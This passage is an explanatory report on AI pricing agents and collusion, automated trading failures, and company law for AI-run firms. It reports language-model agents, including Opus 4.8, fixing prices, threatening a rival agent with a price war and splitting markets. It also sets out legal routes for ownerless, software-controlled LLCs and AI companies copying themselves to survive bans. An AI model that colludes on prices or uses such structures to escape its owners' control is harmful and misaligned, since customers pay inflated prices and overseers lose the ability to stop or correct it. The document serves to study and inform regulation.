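If the rival responds by cutting its price to $1.60, the first machine has to match it. Each then sells 50 drinks at a 10-cent margin and earns $5 a day, $27.50 less than under the cartel. One day of low prices costs the cheater less than it gained by cheating, but two days cost it $55, which is more than it gained. If the cheater expects the low prices to last at least two days, and gives those days' profits nearly as much weight as today's, it does better by leaving its price at $2.15. The threat can therefore keep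 prices high without either machine having to carry it out.

Opus 4.8 made this kind of threat openly. It asked another agent to restore the agreed prices and warned that the others had deeper reserves and would outlast it in a price war.

Economists measure how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly with the profit-gain index:

Profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

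The profit gain index is 0 when firms earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a single company that owned them all would. In the example, if the competitive price is $1.60, the competitive profit is $5 per machine. If a monopolist would charge $2.50 and sell 80 drinks a day, it would earn $80, or $40 per machine. The cartel at $2.15 then has a profit gain of (32.50 − 5) ÷ (40 − 5), or about 0.79.

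A high index doesn't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how the agents would react to a price cut, which can't be determined from prices alone. Two agents might both charge too much because they are bad at setting prices. Customers pay the same in either case, but a new shop can undercut incompetent agents and win their customers, whereas a cartel would retaliate.

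### From Q-learning to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment. Two programs competed in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but their profit gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is the profit expected under competition and 1 is the profit under full collusion.

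The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to roughly where they had been. The programs had learned by trial and error to punish price cuts, as a cartel needs to do.

Older pricing programs had also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, which would take centuries for a shop that changed its prices once a day. For several years, this was a good reason to doubt that the result would matter outside a laboratory. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors could exploit these older programs.

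A study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues provided evidence from a real market. They had no list of which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, they compared places with just two competing stations. Margins didn't change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Ordinary efficiency gains should have raised margins even when only one station adopted it. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn. The researchers couldn't see what happened inside the software, and they may have misjudged which stations were using it.

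Language models remove most of the delay because their training data already covers a good deal about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents built on these models in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the prompt, which an owner might think harmless, had a large effect on how high prices went. The researchers examined what the agents wrote and restarted some of them with different plans, and found that concern about setting off a price war partly explained this behavior. The results also held in auctions.

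Agents can also avoid competing by each taking a different part of the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the goods between themselves. Opus 4.8 made similar deals in some of its runs.

A different prompt might have produced competition in these experiments, but this sensitivity to prompts may make collusion more likely in practice, because owners will keep the prompts that earn the most. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) simulated this by repeatedly rewriting the agents' prompts to raise profits. Collusion was unsteady under the original prompts and appeared only in the averages, whereas agents with the optimised prompts settled on stable prices and shared the profit more evenly. The optimised prompts also worked in new markets, and included advice such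 as keeping a steady discount relative to the rival. An owner could therefore end up with a colluding agent without asking for one, just by choosing the most profitable prompt.

Collusion depends heavily on the number and variety of competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) told agents how much to value future profits. Patient agents kept prices high and impatient ones competed, as predicted by the theory that the threat of punishment sustains collusion. Two patient agents raised prices by 22% and three by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. The rise from two to three is odd, since an extra rival should make a cartel harder to sustain, so the exact figures probably depend on the setup. The drop to 3% is more informative, because it suggests that customers on a street with five competing cafés may have little to fear from this kind of collusion.

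Collusion also failed when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Neither could interpret the other's pricing, and prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds of the experiment. A market with many kinds of pricing software might be fairly safe from collusion for the same reason. But most businesses will probably rent their agents from a few AI companies, which would make such a market less likely.

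All these markets are much simpler than real ones. The agents sell a few goods to simulated customers, while real sellers also face changing costs, new entrants and customers who go elsewhere or buy nothing. Even in these simple markets, the agents in Vending-Bench often failed to keep their agreements, as Sol's one-cent cut and Opus 5's 11 broken truces show. A price agreement that collapses within a day does customers little harm. The German study is the main reason not to count on such collapses, because margins there rose in a real market with much cruder software. That result comes from places with only two stations, though, so it is weak evidence about towns with more competition.

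### Why competition law fits badly

US cartel law requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids any "contract, combination... or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and courts don't penalize companies under it for independently watching and following each other's prices. This rule made sense for human sellers because a judge can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices, and most human cartels are hard to sustain without meetings.

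Cartels that agents arrange by email should be easier to prove, because the emails would be strong evidence of a conspiracy if human managers had sent them. Opus 4.8 even wrote in its private reasoning that "the collusion held perfectly", which is more explicit than the evidence prosecutors usually get. A court could plausibly attribute an agent's emails to its company, as it would an employee's. Criminal charges would be harder to bring, because they usually depend on intent, and the owner may not have known about the emails.

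When agents coordinate only through their prices, there may be no agreement to find. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) says it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the usual sense, and that agents may communicate in ways people don't recognise, which would make tacit and explicit collusion hard to tell apart. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* is less concerned, because nobody can verify what human executives are thinking either, and enforcers look at conduct instead. That is a fair answer on intent, but it doesn't help much if the only conduct is charging a high price, which is legal.

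The leading American case on pricing software avoids this problem because people agreed to share data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and that the software used this to recommend higher rents to all of them. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old. It accepted a court-appointed monitor but did not admit wrongdoing.

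New state laws have mostly targeted shared pricing software. New York has banned software that coordinates rents between landlords since December 2025, whether or not it uses private data. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in all industries, meaning those that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting its recommended price. It also lets plaintiffs start a lawsuit with less evidence of an agreement than federal courts usually require.

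Two cafés whose agents run on the same model might fall within California's definition if the agents track each other's prices. But unless someone coerced the owners, a plaintiff would have to prove a conspiracy, and each could truthfully say that she rented a popular product and told it to make a profit. If the agents run on different models and see only public prices, the law probably doesn't apply.

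The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that lawmakers ban certain kinds of pricing program instead of looking for an agreement between companies. A regulator could put a company's program in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the program retaliates, much as Calvano and colleagues did. This is promising for software with fixed rules, but the results of Fish and colleagues suggest that for a language model, the regulator would also have to test the prompt and repeat the test whenever the owner changed a sentence in it.

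## What automated trading failures show about decisions at machine speed

Programs have bought and sold shares for decades without a person approving each order, so financial markets offer the longest record of what happens when software makes economic decisions on its own. Two American failures are especially useful because regulators investigated both in detail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed for a few minutes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at a single broker, Knight Capital, cost the firm more than $460 million. The programs in both cases followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

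### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company (Waddell & Reed, though the regulators didn't name it) started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned.

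The company had chosen a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The new program sold the same number in 20 minutes.

The 9% rule is weak because trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared. Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the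 first contracts and soon began selling them on. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% as buyers almost vanish |
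| 2:45:28 | Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds collapse, then recover |
| After the close | Exchanges cancel more than 20,000 trades |

Individual shares crashed while the E-mini was already recovering. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could decide whether to continue. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, explains in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that these people couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error. They couldn't trade if the data was wrong and didn't necessarily want to if the prices were real, and many withdrew. Procter & Gamble had lost 23% of its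 value at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman calculated that just $25 million of buying was missing at the price where the loss was 23%.

Once the real buyers had gone, some sales went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that firms posted only because they were required to quote something. According to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016), shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, then were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, so a seller who had lost 50% got nothing back. The disruption was fairly narrow, though, since over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

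### The dispute over what caused it

In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off.

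Sarao's admission doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues studied E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he did. His orders sat well away from the current price, and an excess of sell orders at that distance had little or no relationship with how the price moved next. They found that the fund company's sale, in a market already under stress, was enough to explain the crash.

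That explanation also has critics, including the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (Fortune, 2016). Berman himself pointed out that about half of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45, when the price was rising. He thought the sale did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes.

Researchers have since studied why so few traders stepped in. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) emphasises traders who buy in one market and immediately resell in another, which connects a large seller to buyers everywhere. Just before the crash, price gaps between markets became unusually wide, a sign that these traders had pulled back. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Bart Yueshen call this evidence only "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly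 Fragmented Markets*. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues report on an LSE blog that, in their 2017 study, high-frequency traders bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell. Traditional market makers are supposed to absorb some sudden selling, but these firms absorbed very little.

Most of these explanations are compatible. The sale could have started the fall, and the missing links between markets could have deepened it. Nobody can rerun the day without the sale or without Sarao, and Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers can't see the traders' programs.

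### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The software still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

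In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the on-off setting for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

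Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly work out where it came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the account's limit. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

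Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, roughly $10 million a minute. It lost the money unwinding positions it had never wanted, about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have ended the episode almost immediately, while a person watching the screen would have needed several seconds just to notice the problem.

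Human oversight didn't help Knight much. People saw the position growing and could have disconnected the system, but the firm had never told them when to do so. They tried to repair the software while it was still trading.

### One firm's error and many firms' reactions

Knight's failure was an ordinary mistake that software repeated very quickly. The loss depended on how much Knight lost per minute and how long the program ran before someone stopped it. A firm can reduce the first by limiting its positions, or the second by making the program faster to switch off.

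Crashes like the flash crash are harder to prevent because most of the programs involved did what their owners wanted. A firm can reasonably sell quickly, resell contracts it doesn't want to hold, or stop trading when prices look wrong. The damage came from many firms doing these things at once, and no firm could have found the problem by testing its own software.

A safeguard against one kind of failure can make the other worse. An automatic stop would have prevented most of Knight's losses, but in 2010 automatic stops at many firms removed the buyers that the market needed. Berman compares this to a stadium, where everyone can see if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand.

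### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with a suspicious price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

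The rule already applied to Knight when its software failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the requirements. They hadn't asked what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The failure is a reason not to trust a firm's own certificate, but it doesn't show that pre-trade limits don't work, because Knight had no effective limit at that point in its system. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger financial reason to be careful than the fine did. Knight had also made a few narrow fixes after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to set real prices. Self-interest doesn't reliably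 lead a firm to look for kinds of errors it hasn't yet made.

Circuit breakers pause trading for every firm at the same time, which avoids Berman's half-standing stadium. Exchanges already had breakers for the whole US market in 2010, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. That June, the SEC approved five-minute pauses in individual shares whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. By October these had paused about a dozen shares, and Berman judged the trial a success. He expected the next step to be price bands that let trading continue within set limits, but warned that bands treat only the symptom of a missing buyer. The SEC also banned stub quotes that November, according to a review of the reforms by the US securities industry's trade association (SIFMA, 2020). The ban should prevent trades at one cent, but it can't make anyone offer a sensible price.

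The best-known evidence for pauses is the recovery that followed the five-second halt in the E-mini. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the halt caused it. During the crash, reports of trades in a major share fund arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the joint report concluded that data delays weren't the main cause of the crash. The halt may also have been necessary for the recovery but not enough to cause it alone.

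Flash crashes have continued since 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a sudden swing in US government bonds in October 2014, and INSEAD Knowledge lists one crash in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and several in 2019. The safeguards haven't ended the problem, though it is much harder to tell how many crashes they have prevented or kept small.

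### What regulators now expect from AI agents

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, addressed AI in *Financial Stability in Focus*. It noted that firms' collective behaviour can create risks even when each firm manages its own risks well. That October, committee member Jonathan Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

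By the spring, the committee was more worried. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks will probably increase, "potentially rapidly", and asks for more work on agents in payments and markets. In April, the Bank told Parliament that firms weren't yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was also running simulations and studying whether trading agents would herd, all buying or selling together.

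Deputy governor Sarah Breeden went further in June, urging central banks to adapt fast in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026), reporting on the speech for Reuters, quotes her view that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, but Breeden suggested that AI might need its own. Knight's experience supports her on the human in the loop, since nobody can review orders one by one at that speed. Her main concern was closer to the flash crash. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, explains that she worried about agents all reacting to a signal in the same way, rather than about them behaving irrationally.

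Similar warnings followed in November. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Hall said trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) covers a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who was concerned about traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data and about agents moving customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents act on similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

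Other official warnings about AI and finance have less to do with agents' decisions. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that the board, an international body that monitors the financial system, asked institutions in June to build safeguards against AI risks. But when the board and regulators in the US and Canada warned about AI over the summer, they cited high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks, according to Randall's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026).

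These officials are mostly describing what agents could do. When the Bank reported on what firms were actually doing, in October 2025 and April 2026, it found no systemic risk, so the case for worry still rests largely on what simpler programs did in 2010. AI agents might do better in some respects. For example, an agent that can read the news might recognize that nothing has happened to Procter & Gamble to justify a 23% fall in its share price, and buy the shares. But if most agents run on the same model and mistake the fall for a sign of a real disaster, they could all refuse to buy.

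### How far the comparison reaches

Shops, suppliers and employers have no equivalent of an exchange. Every E-mini order passes through a single marketplace, which can stop them all at once. Exchanges can also cancel a trade fairly easily because they know both sides of it and shares of the same stock are interchangeable. If AI-run cafés across a city suddenly stopped ordering bread, nobody could pause the bread market for five seconds. A bank could freeze an AI-run firm's payments, but it couldn't return the bread to the bakery or give a dismissed worker her job back.

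Investigators would also have less data. The SEC needed three months to assemble the share-trading data for 6 May, even though exchanges record every order. Nobody keeps a similar record of the emails, purchases and refunds of thousands of small businesses.

However, most businesses operate far more slowly than a stock market. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, while Luna makes only dozens of decisions a day at Andon Market. When the Stockholm café's agent ordered 6,000 napkins, staff could see the mistake when the boxes arrived. Delivery times and stockrooms give people a chance to catch an error before it spreads, and a shop with bread in the freezer can wait for its supplier to reply.

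Firms that do everything online have less of this protection. An agent that buys advertising or issues refunds could repeat a mistake thousands of times overnight. The equivalent of a pre-trade limit would work well here if the bank or payment company enforced it before the money left. A screen that shows the owner how much the agent has spent would be little better than the one at Knight. A spending limit mainly protects the owner, though. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result.

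The flash crash could have a slower equivalent in ordinary trade. Suppose a retailer has 50 suppliers, each with an agent instructed to demand cash in advance from any customer that looks likely to fail. A newspaper reports one bad month of sales, and all 50 agents demand cash that afternoon. The retailer could have paid everyone within a month but can't pay them all that day, so it fails. Human credit managers sometimes cause the same kind of collapse, but they usually take days or weeks, which gives the retailer time to call them or arrange a loan. A supplier could restore some of that time by having its agent consult a person before it demands cash from an established customer. But if the retailer did fail, that supplier would probably lose more than those whose agents had acted immediately.

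## Whether existing company law lets an AI run a company

An AI agent has no legal rights of its own, but it can act in the name of a company it controls. The law usually requires corporations to have human directors, though some legal scholars think an LLC can operate without any people.

### The rights that come with a company

*Salomon v Salomon*, an English case from 1897, shows how literally judges can read company law. The statute at the time required a company to have seven shareholders. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, gave one share each to his wife and five of his children and kept the other 20,001. After the business failed, the Court of Appeal held that Parliament had meant seven people with a real stake in the company, and that Salomon should cover its debts. The House of Lords disagreed. It held that the company was a separate legal person because it had seven shareholders and the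 statute required nothing more. English law has not made AI a legal person, and in mid-2026 the law firm Trowers & Hamlins knew of no proposal before Parliament to do so.

American courts have also given corporations constitutional rights. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists rights to privacy, legal representation, free speech, equal protection of the laws and protection from unreasonable searches. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend money to influence elections, although they still can't donate directly to candidates for federal office. The judges expected voters to be able to see who was paying, but LoPucki points out that the funders have often hidden behind several layers of companies.

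An AI-run company would have these rights because it is a company. If Andon Labs replaced Luna with another model tomorrow, the shop would keep its stock and contracts, and Luna would have no claim for unfair dismissal. LoPucki treats the company's rights as effectively the algorithm's own, which seems too strong while a human owner can switch the software off, because the software uses the rights only with the owner's permission. The view is much closer to the truth for an ownerless firm, where nobody can withdraw that permission.

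Legislators could also make the AI itself a legal person, so that it could be a director or partner in its own name. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) thinks this would be desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool.

### Rules that require a human director

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every corporate director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. But the same section of its *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation's charter, its founding document, give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". A charter can't name an AI, because an AI isn't a person, but it can name a limited liability company that an AI might control.

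LoPucki tried part of this in 2016 by registering a Delaware company, BA 230 Corporation, with a charter stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The state accepted the filing. This is some evidence that the human-director rule is only a default, but it is weaker than a court ruling, because officials who accept a filing don't usually decide whether it would survive a lawsuit. Many other states base their corporate laws on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that lets shareholders agree to abolish the board.

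LoPucki also compared company law in eight places outside the United States. In all eight, one company could own another, but most required at least one human to act for the business. The table shows the law in seven of the eight as of 2018.

| Type of company | Humans required | Limits on that requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UK company | One director | Two corporate directors could outvote the human |
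| German GmbH (private company) | One director | The owner could dismiss the director at any time |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | The owner could dismiss the director but not take over the core duties |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | The supervisor served a fixed three-year term |
| Japanese LLC | One representative, if a company manages it | The owner could replace the representative |
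| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Their duties were mostly filing and compliance |
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Not applicable |

Switzerland and China came closest to requiring a human who could actually stop an AI. Elsewhere, the rules mostly gave the authorities a person to hold responsible, who could leave the decisions to someone else.

Nominee directors already do this for a living, lending their names to companies and following the owner's instructions. LoPucki cites two who each appeared as director of more than 4,000 companies. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, whoever appointed them, but an owner can usually replace one who won't cooperate. To expose such arrangements, British law requires companies to disclose any "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are used to following. Since an AI isn't a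 person, the rule would probably apply only to a human or company behind it.

The requirement still has some value because a nominee can face a fine or disqualification for what the company does. A nominee who learns that the orders come from software might ask for more money or a veto.

### Bayern's route to an LLC without members

LLCs have fewer fixed rules than corporations. An LLC is governed mostly by its operating agreement, a private contract that sets out who makes decisions and how. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first argued in 2014 that such an agreement could put software in charge. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains the basic idea, which is that a contract can give legal effect to whatever a program decides. For example, two people could agree that one will pay the other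 whatever price a program displays at noon.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the route in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property in it.
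4. The founder gives up membership, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue, and its operating agreement still requires it to follow the program. No owner is left to change the program's goal or take the profits. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, and could simply hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. But the LLC would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit generally loses it.

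The fourth step is the weak point. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC with no members dissolves unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set in the operating agreement. A founder could try setting that period at 500 years. But the statute doesn't specify the LLC's status during that time, and a judge could reasonably read the exception as giving a dead owner's heirs time to settle the estate.

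Even dissolution wouldn't end the LLC at once. It would first have to wind up, which means selling its property and paying its debts. Bayern argues that software could stay in control during this process, which might take years. The Delaware statute gives his argument less support, because it assigns winding up to "persons", and software isn't one.

Bayern describes a way to leave an LLC without a human owner and keep it from dissolving. The founder sets up two LLCs with operating agreements that let software make their decisions. Each LLC becomes a member of the other, and the founder then leaves both. Neither dissolves for lack of a member, but no human owns either. LoPucki describes a similar pair of Delaware corporations that manage each other. Britain and Switzerland prohibited this kind of circular ownership when he compared their laws, but American LLC statutes generally don't.

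Another version keeps human members, who own the company, but leaves them almost no control over it. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, in which any change needs the agreement of 990. The founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so no change can pass. In a simpler version, four friends who support the project agree that they can interfere with the software only if all four consent.

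### Whether a court would accept it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer is Bayern's main critic. According to Bayern's summary, Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". It also calls a manager "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that legislators had humans in mind.

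Bayern has a good answer to the objections based on the statute's wording. New York's definition of an LLC can't mean that an LLC ceases to exist as soon as it loses its last member, because the same statute lets the LLC continue in some cases. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Despite the words "him or her", companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

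But these examples mostly involve LLCs that are meant to get an owner later. Some founders register "shelf" LLCs in advance and add members when they are ready to use them. A rule that allows an LLC to lack an owner temporarily doesn't clearly allow one that will never have an owner. Bayern recognises that the two kinds of LLC have different purposes, but thinks Scherer's reading of the statutes would rule out both.

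Scherer also argues that judges would refuse to read the statutes in a way that leads to an absurd result. Bayern replies with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human is behind the company. If a judge dissolved the LLC, it isn't obvious who should get the house, and the seller has already received a fair price. The neighbours may dislike living next to a robot, but it hasn't wronged them. It could also be hard to find someone to bring the case. In Delaware, only a member or manager can ask a court to dissolve an LLC on the ground that it can no longer carry on its business as agreed.

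The example is convenient for Bayern because nobody gets hurt. If the robot had flooded the house next door and its LLC had no money, the judge would have a victim in court and a strong reason to look behind the company. Bayern also accepts that the state could itself sue to dissolve an LLC. *Salomon* supports his approach to reading statutes, since the Lords enforced the rule on shareholders as Parliament had written it. The case gives less support to his conclusion, because everyone knew who Salomon was and where to find him.

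No court appears to have ruled on a deliberately ownerless LLC. The paired LLCs seem more likely to hold up in court than the LLC with no members, because they satisfy the membership rule instead of relying on an exception to it. Bayern's approach could work even if only one state accepted it, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about how it is run, a principle called the internal affairs doctrine. An LLC accepted in that state could do business in the others, which might not notice that it had no owner because operating agreements are usually private.

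### Why LoPucki doubts that states would close the route

Bayern thinks legislators could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the result. LoPucki thinks competition between states would stop them. A state earns fees from each company it registers, and founders can register in one state and operate in another. A state that banned AI-run companies would therefore lose fees to other states without getting rid of the companies. He thinks the same competition is why governments already know very little about who controls the companies they register.

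He is worried mainly because he expects AI-run companies to have their greatest advantage in crime. A court can't imprison them, and they can copy themselves easily. In one of his examples, an AI-run company has put a copy of itself in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction has a 90% chance of banning such companies. On average, one copy survives. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real chance may be lower, since governments often follow one another, and a scandal in one place could lead to bans in several.

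The argument about fees also has a gap. Hardly anyone wants a company with no owner, so a state could ban them and lose very little business. Enforcing the ban would lose it more, because to find the ownerless companies the state would have to ask every company who owns it, and LoPucki believes many customers are paying for secrecy. His argument therefore depends less on demand for AI-run companies than on demand for anonymous ones, which is much better established.

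States also have some power over companies registered elsewhere. They can seize property within their borders and set conditions for doing business there, as long as they don't interfere too much with trade between states. Several European countries go further and require a company to register where it has its headquarters. These powers would work fairly well against a shop or café, but much less so against an online service that could move its software to a server abroad.

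Some states have moved towards AI-run companies. Reyes (2021) reports that several had changed their business laws to accommodate companies that run on code. In an article about Delaware's draft law, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) warn that the business will move offshore if the United States doesn't accommodate it. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so LoPucki could fairly cite this as an example of the competition he described.

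### The 2023 *Science* essay

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay of Stanford's legal informatics centre brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science*. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), suggests that entities without human direction may soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. They accept that LLC law leaves room for this, but their conclusion is almost the opposite of LoPucki's. They would rather give an AI a legal form than try to ban powerful AI, because a legal form would give people a defined target to sue. They also want developers to train AI agents to follow the law and to build other agents that check compliance.

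Gervais and Nay (2023) add in a newspaper article about the same idea, *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, that insurance could help. Businesses often refuse to deal with a company that has no liability cover, so an AI that needs to keep its company insured has a reason to learn the law and obey it.

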